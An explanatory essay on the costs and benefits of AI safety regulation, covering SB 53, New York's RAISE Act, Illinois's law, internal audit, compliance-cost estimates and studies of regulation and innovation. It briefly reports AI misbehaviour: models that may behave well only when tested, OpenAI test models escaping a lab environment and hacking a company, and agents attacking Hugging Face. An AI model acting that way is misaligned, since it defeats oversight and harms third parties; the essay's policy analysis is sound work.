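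Yet these measures mostly leave the hard choices to the companies. Under SB 53, the developer still decides which abilities count as too dangerous and what protections to apply. Because companies can be fined for breaking their own commitments, the law could even lead them to word their frameworks more cautiously and commit to less. If a government writes an RSP into law this way, the law will also lack a risk threshold.

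SB 53 is thus roughly what both sides predicted. The defenders expected voluntary policies to lead to law, and simeon_c expected the law to adopt their weaknesses. We can't tell who was right without knowing what California would have passed if no company had written a framework. It might have passed something stricter, or nothing at all because it had no model to copy. Industry lobbying and the fear of losing companies to other states could also explain a light law, even if voluntary policies didn't crowd out a stricter one.

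Voluntary policies may also postpone law without preventing it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of companies, activists and regulators, found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. One defender who replied to simeon_c thought their real disagreement was about how much a delay matters. The defender accepted that current RSPs were insufficient, but expected many further chances to strengthen the rules as AI grew more important to the economy. simeon_c thought there would be too little time. If the defender was right, legislatures that began by requiring frameworks can be expected to set minimum safeguards or limits on acceptable risk before a model appears that needs them.

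## The case that the costs are worth paying

Defenders of AI safety governance rarely deny that it takes time and money, but they argue that it prevents larger losses. Some add that good rules can save companies time. By 2026 several leading developers were asking for ways to slow down.

### Schuett's argument for internal audit

Schuett argues that every frontier developer should have an internal audit team. He worries that a developer's safety tests can mislead its managers. Staff may not test for the ability that turns out to matter, and lab results may not hold once the public uses the model. A model might also learn to behave well only when it recognises a test. The researchers who test a model during training are often the ones who built it, and they want to launch it. Auditors could examine how the company chose its tests, sit in when staff discuss the results, and challenge interpretations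 that favour launching on schedule.

Safety frameworks create a similar temptation. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all included commitments to pause if protections were too weak for a model's abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to decide that the protections are good enough. Auditors could attend meetings and interview people to find out whether the company was keeping its promises or merely ticking boxes. If a boss threatened to fire an engineer for objecting to a release, she could tell the auditors, who could take her concern to the board without sensitive details leaving the company.

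Schuett acknowledges that executives and senior researchers may find auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and may resist them if an audit could expose their own mistakes. Managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent, so he wants outside auditors as well. Few people know both AI and auditing, and nobody has yet worked out methods for auditing a frontier developer. A company that hired the wrong people could therefore end up with friction and a false sense of security, and little benefit.

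Schuett uses an imagined case to address delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the risk assessment and reported them to the board, which might have asked for the assessment to be improved and repeated. This could have delayed the release by more weeks or months. He argues that the delay would have been good for society and possibly for OpenAI too, because rushed releases can be costly. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value, and its share price fell 9%, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

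The Bard example shows that haste can hurt a company, but it doesn't show that internal audit would have helped. Auditors check how a company manages risk, and might never have looked at the answers in a product demonstration. Investors may also have sold because they feared that Google was falling behind, in which case a later launch could have cost it even more. Schuett also doesn't identify a harm that a longer assessment of GPT-4 would have prevented.

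His argument is stronger if it doesn't depend on those examples. When auditors show that a risk assessment was wrong, the company learns that it was about to launch without knowing the risk, and the time spent on repairs is useful. But auditors also take up time when they find nothing wrong. Whether internal audit is worthwhile depends on whether, over many launches, the benefit of the useful delays outweighs the time lost to the others.

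### When governance pays for itself

A safety measure is worth having if the fall in the probability of a disaster, multiplied by the loss the disaster would cause, exceeds the compliance cost plus the cost of delay:

Δp × L > C + D

Here Δp is the fall in probability, L the loss, C the compliance cost and D the cost of delay.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a developer spends $50 million to comply with an audit rule, the resulting delay costs $500 million, and the disaster the rule is meant to prevent would cost $100 billion. The rule's costs total $550 million, or 0.55% of the loss from the disaster, so the rule breaks even if it lowers the disaster's probability by 0.55 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.45%.

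Most of that cost comes from delay. Halving the developer's compliance cost would still leave the rule needing to lower the probability by 0.525 points, while halving the delay would reduce the requirement to 0.3 points. In a case like this, a regulator who wants to lower a rule's cost should focus more on speeding up decisions than on cutting paperwork.

The larger the assumed loss, the smaller the fall in probability that the rule has to achieve:

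| Assumed loss | Fall in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5.5 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.55 percentage points |
| $300 billion | 0.18 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.055 percentage points |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could soon be capable of taking over the entire internet. He says this could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is roughly the scale of the third row. This is one executive's fear, not a measured estimate, but for anyone who shares it, a safety rule would only have to reduce the risk very slightly to justify the costs in the example.

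People who accept the formula can still reach opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks the $100 billion disaster has only a 0.1% chance of happening will reject the rule, because it must lower the probability by 0.55 percentage points and removing the whole risk would lower it by only 0.1. At a starting probability of 1%, the rule has to remove 55% of the risk, and at 5% it has to remove only 11%. Someone who counts unseen losses, such as those to patients who wait longer for a treatment, will put a much higher figure on delay. If the delay costs $5 billion, the rule must lower the probability by 5.05 points. Critics who expect regulation to draw staff away from useful safety work think it would raise the probability, so for them a larger possible loss makes the rule look worse.

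The formula is least helpful for human extinction. If the loss is treated as practically infinite, the formula justifies almost any rule, even one with a one-in-a-billion chance of helping. It also requires an estimate of how much a particular rule reduces the risk, which accident records can't provide.

A company might turn down a measure that is good for everyone else because the company pays for compliance and delay, while much of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. If a developer worth $20 billion went bankrupt, its owners could lose no more than $20 billion, so the audit in the example is worth its cost to them only if it lowers the probability of disaster by at least 2.75 percentage points. An audit that lowered it by one point would be well worth the cost to society but would lose the owners money. This weakens Schuett's suggestion that delay may serve the company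 too, but supports his conclusion that developers should not be left to "grade their own homework" and that governments may eventually have to require internal audit.

The company's costs can also overstate the cost to society. Customers who buy from a rival instead of waiting still get a product, so part of the $500 million has only moved from one company to another.

### Whether good rules save time

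If good rules speed companies up, regulation causes less delay and could even save time. The law professor Abiri (2025) makes this claim in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, where he attacks what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that oversight slows companies enough to matter, and that arriving first makes a country safer even if it deploys AI hastily.

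As evidence that the American lead won't last, Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, where the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. A lead that disappears within months is less valuable, but a short delay is also enough to lose it, so these figures don't clearly favour regulation. In 2026, however, the commentator Alberto thought that two American companies dominated the frontier and that China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's position (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). If Alberto is right, the US can slow down without losing its lead, but for a reason that contradicts Abiri's.

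Abiri's evidence that governance saves time comes mostly from outside AI safety:

- IBM reported that adopting standards for recording where data comes from cut the time it needs to clear data for use by 58% for data from third parties and 62% for its own.
- The UK's financial regulator runs a "sandbox", a scheme in which companies try out new products under supervision. It cut the average time to authorisation by 40% compared with the regulator's usual process.
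- The US drug regulator's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade after a 2012 one.

IBM was reporting on its own programme, and clearing data is only one step in building an AI system. The other two cases compare a faster form of regulation with a slower one. They show that a regulator can waste less of a company's time, but not that companies move faster under a good rule than under no rule. Companies that successfully completed the sandbox also attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may already have been stronger businesses.

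Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence from AI regulation, but the 57% who named clear rules as the main driver of market growth were referring to digital assets, not AI. He also relies on the Porter hypothesis, the idea that well-designed environmental rules can prompt enough innovation to offset their cost.

Abiri's most relevant example is from China, where Baidu waited roughly six months for regulators to complete a compulsory security assessment of its chatbot. Once developers had standardised their paperwork, most leading Chinese models got through the process within weeks. Abiri accepts that badly designed regulation causes harm, and cites the burden that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law, placed on small banks.

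Abiri argues that companies can plan around shared rules and fixed deadlines more easily than around sporadic enforcement. The US government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 were an example of sporadic enforcement. If governments will step in anyway when a model frightens them, developers may lose less time under rules they knew about in advance.

### Developers who asked for a slower pace

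In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter to the US government. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta AI's chief scientist and Amodei. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had broken out of a lab environment and hacked another company. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter.

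Despite that headline, the signatories asked the government to support an international effort to build the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI research, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The newsletter writer thezvi stresses this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and thinks it let people sign who were not yet convinced that a slowdown was needed. Some signatories had doubts even about this request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes an OpenAI researcher who hoped the resulting governance would not become sprawling or excessive. A Google employee feared that pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

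The letter's central argument is about competition. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and a country that does so may lose its lead. If all developers slow down together, each loses fewer customers, but the public still waits longer for new AI systems because no faster rival is offering them.

In September Amodei went further and wrote that the industry "must slow the pace", because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

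Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous AI behaves. Current models do show dangerous behaviour, so he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a delay of the same length would improve safety more now than it would have then, but only if developers spend the time on safety research. A law that slowed the release of models without changing what researchers worked on could cause just as much delay and reduce the risk much less.

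According to Alberto, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, while President Trump refused. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a US law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI. He still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of this but doubts that it would bind a reluctant company, because a developer could write a risk report that met the law and revealed little.

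### Whether the leaders would gain

Critics replied that Amodei was asking for protection from competitors. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused him of wanting antitrust law suspended so that the companies could "form a cartel", as quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same charge and predicts that the rules would crush new companies.

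A coordinated slowdown does raise an antitrust problem, because customers normally lose when competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, and competition law exists partly to stop such agreements. Supporters of a slowdown anticipated this. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that developers pause together when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and named antitrust law as a major obstacle. In one version of their scheme, the law requires the pause, so the companies would not have to agree on it among themselves. Amodei likewise wants the government to mediate, or at least permit, talks between the companies.

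Townhall adds that audits are a fixed cost, while legal liability grows with the harm a product does, and that Amodei's September essay left liability out. Amodei has since written that complying with a safety law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Both articles also question the independence of METR, the evaluator he named, saying it shares donors or backers with Anthropic. That is a good reason to let someone other than the developer choose and pay its evaluators, but a weaker reason to have no evaluators, since the developer would then be checking itself.

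Fixed costs matter less for Meta, the rival that Townhall considers most exposed. Meta made over $60 billion in profit in 2025 and can easily afford audits. Its open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and Townhall expects them to catch up unless the government prevents it. A slowdown could do so if every company had to improve at the same reduced rate, because their ranking would stay the same. Amodei invites the suspicion that a slowdown would protect the leading companies when he promises that coordinated pacing would not make frontier developers sacrifice "commercial advantage".

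The pattern of support for the idea doesn't fit a simple plot by the leaders. Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, although Meta declined to comment on it. Amodei published his September essay just before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* points out that talk of danger at that time could have lowered the price or postponed the sale. Anthropic also delayed training its next model without waiting for a law. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify that delay, but notes that Anthropic also disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

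A law could also slow the leaders without protecting them. If it applied only to models more capable than any already on sale, the leader would have to wait while its competitors caught up. Anthropic's support for such a law would be much better evidence of good faith than its support for one that slowed every company equally.

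## What compliance costs and who pays

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 now regulate frontier developers directly, and the EU AI Act also has rules for them. The state laws cover few companies and mostly require documents. Some of the largest cost figures in the debate come from privacy rules, which apply to tens of thousands of ordinary businesses.

### Which companies the laws cover

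All three state laws define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it counts as a large frontier developer and has many more duties. A company that only uses other developers' models, or builds applications on them, is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York.

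According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, frontier developers below the revenue line must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as its release date and intended uses. They can put these details in the model card. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, for example if they lose control of a model and someone is hurt.

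Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including how they identify dangerous abilities and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must review it every year and justify any important change within 30 days. In California and New York, they must also send the state a summary, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

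New York's law was tougher before the legislature amended it in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amendment introduced the revenue threshold in place of one based on computing power. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois followed the same template in July but added an annual audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes. These are the main remaining differences:

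| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

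The EU sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, so it covers more models. The EU AI Act also regulates high-risk uses of AI, including by companies that have never trained a model.

A threshold fixed in computing operations will cover more companies as computing power gets cheaper. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will probably be far less capable than the best models of their time. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a threshold set too broadly burdens relatively benign models.

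California and New York can both change which companies their laws cover. California's technology department may recommend new definitions to the legislature, while New York's regulator can write rules itself. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. If the two states choose differently, their laws could lose much of their current consistency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

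### Where the duties repeat or conflict

Suppose that on a Monday morning a developer confirms that one of its models escaped its control and injured someone, and that the danger has passed. From 2028, when the rules in New York, Illinois and California will all apply in full, New York and Illinois will require a report by Thursday morning, while California will allow 15 days. The developer can meet both deadlines by filing all its reports by Thursday morning. The cost comes from preparing separate reports for California's emergency services office, New York's financial regulator and the Illinois emergency agency.

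In New York, the reporting period also begins as soon as the developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. The company's lawyers may therefore have to decide whether to report before its engineers know what went wrong.

The EU's reporting duty is less certain. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty's scope depends on one definition, and that this uncertainty may partly explain why companies report too little. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. A company may file fewer reports under a vague duty, but it may still have to pay lawyers to work out what the duty means.

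The frameworks themselves involve little duplication. California asks developers how they "approach" the ten topics and New York asks how they "handle" them, but Gluck thinks this difference may have no practical effect. OpenAI has published a single governance framework designed to fit all three state laws.

A frontier developer can mostly satisfy differing state AI laws by obeying the strictest, which weakens a common complaint about such differences. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, who observes that state privacy laws follow different models, so a business may not be able to satisfy them all this way. A frontier developer must still make separate filings, pay the fees that New York and Illinois charge, and meet the duties that only one state imposes. New York divides the running costs of its oversight office among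 the large developers.

A federal law could remove some of this repetition. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But in November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Illinois could then keep any requirement that went further than the federal law. Illinois's law accepts compliance with a federal standard as a substitute only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

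*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the Constitution already limits how heavily a state may burden trade with the rest of the country. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote it for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups.

Even some free-market analysts accept the core of these laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. AEI also published Will Rinehart's estimates of what AI laws cost, which are higher than governments' own.

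### What governments predicted

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines two official forecasts. The first was for a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required companies with advanced models or large computing clusters to report to the government every quarter. The department predicted that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year complying, and expected there to be between zero and 15 of them. That works out to about 333 hours per company if there were 15, or 1,000 if there were five.

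Trade groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency payments, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. In another forecast, Californian officials used a wage of $100.61 an hour for lawyers. At that rate, 333 hours would cost about $33,500, and Wan's lowest figure is 17 times as much. The rule was only a proposal, so nobody could check either number against a company's accounts.

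The second forecast covered changes to California's privacy rules. Businesses would have to assess the risks of how they process personal information, and let customers opt out of having software make important decisions about them. Economists working for the state asked people in industry how long a risk assessment would take, and settled on 120 hours in the first year. They multiplied this by an average wage of $56.40 an hour, which gives $6,768 per business.

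The wage is a simple average of what office staff, compliance officers and lawyers earn, so it assumes that each group does a third of the work. The economists also did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law would need an assessment, so they calculated the total for a quarter, half and all of them, and averaged the three results to get $207 million. For the rules on automated decisions, they used their own judgement of the hours required and got $835 million.

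Rinehart objects that the upper estimate should assume every business has to comply, and that many small ones would hire outsiders. At the $148 an hour he found for cybersecurity consultants, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760. These criticisms are reasonable, but his ten-year totals are harder to follow. He values the official estimate for risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years. Yet the inputs he quotes are $207 million for the first year and at most $62 million for each later year, which add up to at most about $765 million, even before he discounts future costs.

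Two groups can also reach different totals from the same study. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, disagreed over what the EU AI Act would cost, although both used figures from a CEPS study. Calculating a total from the cost per AI system requires assumptions about how many systems the law covers and how many of their makers already do what it requires. A critic who assumes that the law covers most systems, and that their makers must start from nothing, can get a total many times larger than a defender's from the same cost per system.

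The same caution applies to promised savings. The EU has presented its Digital Omnibus, the package that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, as a way to save businesses money. Such a saving is calculated by subtracting the forecast cost of the new rules from that of the old ones, so errors in either forecast affect the result. Postponement also saves a company less than cancellation would, because it still has to pay once the rules apply.

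### Estimates from language models

Rinehart told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a company subject to each rule and estimate the hours compliance would take. For the Commerce Department's reporting rule, they estimated 280, 1,140 and 380 hours, respectively, in the first year. ChatGPT and Grok were fairly close to the department's own figure of 333, but Claude's estimate was about four times ChatGPT's.

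For the first year of California's risk assessments, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours and ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250, compared with the official 120. Rinehart concludes that the language models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources". This is too strong for the first year, since some of ChatGPT's figures were lower than the official ones. For later years, all three models' cost estimates were much higher than those of the state's economists. That is a plausible criticism of the official forecast, but three language models trained on much of the same text can easily share a mistake.

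In June 2025 he applied a similar method to the RAISE bill. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for a frontier developer's first year, and 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. At the lawyers' wage of $100.61, the first year would cost:

1,070 × $100.61 ≈ $108,000

2,810 × $100.61 ≈ $283,000

For a company with revenue of $500 million, the lowest at which the main duties now apply, the first-year cost is between 0.02% and 0.06% of revenue. Specialist lawyers may charge far more than the wage assumed in this estimate, but even at ten times that wage, the cost would be at most 0.6% of revenue. Later years would cost between $28,000 and $161,000 at the original wage.

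These hours are for the bill before New York amended it, when it required regular outside audits and prohibited the release of "unreasonably" risky models. The final law has no audit requirement, but it has the ownership statement and the fee. The estimate also leaves out the cost of testing models, building safeguards and waiting to launch. Rinehart treats the width of the range as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be. It may reflect the method just as much, because the language models worked without any company's records.

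### Why nobody knows what companies spend

These figures are all predictions of how long the work will take, multiplied by a wage, rather than measurements of actual spending. Such forecasts have a poor record. Rinehart cites a GAO review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Officials told GAO they were sceptical of their own numbers.

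Even well-known compliance cost totals are often forecasts. For example, Truth on the Market writes that California's privacy act "imposed an estimated $55 billion in compliance costs", which can sound like money businesses have already paid.

To measure what SB 53 costs a developer, a researcher would need the company's payroll and legal bills from before and after the law took effect in January 2026, and would have to subtract whatever the company would have spent anyway. The extra cost may be small for the twelve companies that had already published safety frameworks, but a developer that had never written one would have to do so from scratch.

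The paperwork may also be the cheapest part of compliance. A lawyer can draft a promise to test every model for dangerous abilities in an afternoon, but keeping it takes researchers and computing power for as long as the company releases models. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, roughly 700 times the highest first-year cost calculated from Rinehart's hours.

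No state law requires Anthropic's contract, so it is not a compliance cost. If a law did require outside evaluation on that scale, a company with revenue of $500 million would have to spend 40% of that revenue on it. Illinois does require audits. As The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) points out, the profession that would carry them out does not yet exist, so their price is hard to predict.

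### Whether size thresholds protect small companies

Reason (2025) extends the fixed-cost argument to differing state AI laws, which it argues effectively shut start-ups with little capital out of the market. If a company with $10 million in revenue had to do the work in Rinehart's estimate for the RAISE bill, it would spend 1.1% to 2.8% of its revenue, about 50 times the share a company with $500 million in revenue would spend.

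The thresholds largely shield start-ups from compliance costs. Start-ups that build on someone else's model are exempt, and those that train their own frontier model have only the lighter duties. The direct cost of these laws therefore falls mainly on the larger companies that critics say benefit from them.

There is little direct evidence of what small companies pay to comply with AI laws. Much of the argument that these laws hurt them relies on reasoning about fixed costs or on studies of privacy law. Even California's official forecast can't show whether small businesses pay more, because it assumes the same 120 hours for a business of any size.

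The revenue threshold is crude. SB 53 counts the revenue of every affiliate, and its text, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an affiliate by control. A small lab that a large corporation controls therefore has the full set of duties, while an independent lab with billions of dollars from investors but few sales does not. The independent lab could build an equally dangerous model without having to publish a framework, so sparing companies with low revenue also leaves a gap in the law's protection.

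*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends regulating large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. It points out that a model's risk increasingly depends on the software and hardware around it, and that a definition based on the model's features may soon be out of date. The state laws use both approaches, since they define a frontier developer by its model and a large one by its revenue.

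A start-up might limit its growth to keep revenue below $500 million. That seems unlikely while crossing the threshold costs a few hundred thousand dollars in paperwork, but expensive audits could make it more tempting. The FRONTIER Act would add requirements in more steps as companies grow. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their frameworks. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough.

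In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary on the bill, Amuse on X accepts that these tiers spare a "garage lab" but worries about a shortage of assessors. If only three firms could do the work and every appointment took nine months, a new lab might run out of money while it waited. The bill would have GAO check each year whether there were enough assessors, but it would not guarantee a growing company a place in the queue, and the largest developers could probably pay more to be first.

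### Costs that reach small companies indirectly

A company that the law does not cover can still incur costs because its suppliers must comply. A developer that must report an incident within 72 hours may need its business customers to report problems quickly, and can require this in their contracts. A start-up that builds a customer-service tool on the developer's model might then have to monitor the tool, keep records and have someone on call. Tam's *United States*, an article from the law firm Baker McKenzie, advises businesses to check their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. It also suggests that they limit what their AI systems are allowed to do and make sure they can switch off autonomous functions.

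Some of these precautions are sensible whatever the law requires, so their whole cost should not be counted as a cost of regulation. Developers can raise their prices to recover fees and audit costs. Small customers have little power to negotiate, but the increase may be slight if the developer spreads the cost over millions of users.

Small companies are more exposed to rules on how businesses use AI. According to California's privacy forecast, a business that had to carry out a risk assessment and change its automated decision system would spend up to $39,578 in the first year, even if it had never trained a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such rules to burden AI developers too, because businesses will buy less AI if the rules make it expensive to use.

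## Whether regulation slows innovation

Comparing Europe with the United States, as critics of AI regulation often do, can't show how much regulation contributes to the gap in leading AI companies. Europe regulates technology more strictly and has produced fewer of these companies, but it also differs in venture capital, energy prices, the supply of experienced researchers and the size of its home market. Since 2013, US venture capital funds have raised about $800 billion more than EU funds, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. These differences would remain if Europe repealed its technology laws tomorrow. Europe also isn't stricter in every field, since until recently it approved high-risk medical devices on much less evidence than the US did.

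Researchers can get closer to an answer with a natural experiment. They find a rule that applied to some companies but not to very similar ones, or that took effect on a known date, and compare the two groups or periods. The companies that the rule did not cover show roughly what the others would have done without it. The more similar the groups, the more reliable the result. The best-known studies of this kind concern labour, privacy and medical rules, which affect far more companies than frontier AI laws do.

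### French companies that stayed small

When a French company reaches 50 employees, its new legal duties include creating a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, establishing a health and safety committee and appointing a union representative. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses this threshold to study how regulation affects patenting, since a company with 49 employees is much like one with 51 but has fewer duties.

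Aghion and colleagues followed 182,347 companies that started with between 10 and 100 employees, from 1994 to 2007. Larger companies were generally more likely to have a patent, but the share with a patent dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Above 50, the share rose more slowly with company size than it did among smaller companies. They did not see the same slowdown in data from the UK and the US, where labour rules don't become much heavier at 50 employees.

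Unambitious managers might both keep a company small and invent little, so a second test looked at manufacturers that export. When foreign demand for a company's products grew for reasons outside its control, the company usually patented more. A market 10% larger led to about 1.1% more patents. Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, as if they were reluctant to grow past the threshold.

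To estimate the effect on the whole economy, the authors treated the rules as a tax on profit, τ. They compared how steeply patenting rose with company size above and below the threshold. In their model, the steepness above divided by the steepness below equals (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)), where η describes how quickly the returns to research spending diminish. They measured the ratio as 0.949 and took η = 1.5 from earlier research, which gives:

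(1 − τ)² = 0.949

τ ≈ 0.026

According to the model, a 2.6% tax on profit lowers innovation by 5.7% and reduces yearly economic growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from existing companies inventing less, and about a tenth comes from fewer new companies.

The 5.7% loss is much less certain than the drop in patents near the threshold. The loss is 9.2% if η is 1.3 and 2.9% if η is 2. In the paper's simulations of the uncertainty in its patenting measurements, a quarter of the losses were below about 1% and a quarter were above 10.5%.

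The harm was also confined to incremental patents, which make small improvements. The authors think a company that crosses the threshold wants an invention big enough to justify the extra duties. If so, the country loses its less valuable inventions first. But Griffith and Macartney's earlier study of multinational companies found that strict employment law reduced radical inventions but not incremental ones.

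California's SB 53 has a similar threshold, at $500 million in revenue. If a company just above that threshold made a profit of $50 million, a 2.6% tax on that profit would cost it $1.3 million, more than four times the highest first-year paperwork cost calculated from Rinehart's hours. Companies therefore have less reason to stay small than they do in France. A French manufacturer can also remain profitable at 49 employees for years, while a frontier developer that stopped growing would soon be unable to pay for its next model.

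### Apps and start-ups under Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies may use personal data and lets regulators fine them up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is more. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of the available apps, and a 47.2% fall in the rate at which new ones appeared, to the law.

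The missing apps probably included some that would have been popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, so developers evidently could not predict which apps would succeed and cancel only the likely failures. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps. This figure leaves out any gain in privacy that users don't notice.

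Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google removed many of the missing apps itself. In their critique, which the University of Oxford (2022) published, they point out that Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps in December 2017 and then removed those whose developers had not updated them. Google had not removed apps on that scale in ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store shrank by only about a tenth after the law took effect. Less than 18% of the revenue in Google's store came from Europe, which makes it harder to believe that a European law drove out a third of the apps.

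Google may have acted partly because of the GDPR. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, note that Google, Apple and other large platforms began announcing tighter data rules in the month before the law took effect. That could explain some of the removals in May, but it is unlikely to explain those in March.

This objection is weaker against the finding about new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. But the numbers began to fall in both stores in 2017, well before the law applied. Developers may have been preparing for it, or the market may have been filling up. The GDPR covers any app that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is based, so the researchers had no clearly unaffected apps for comparison.

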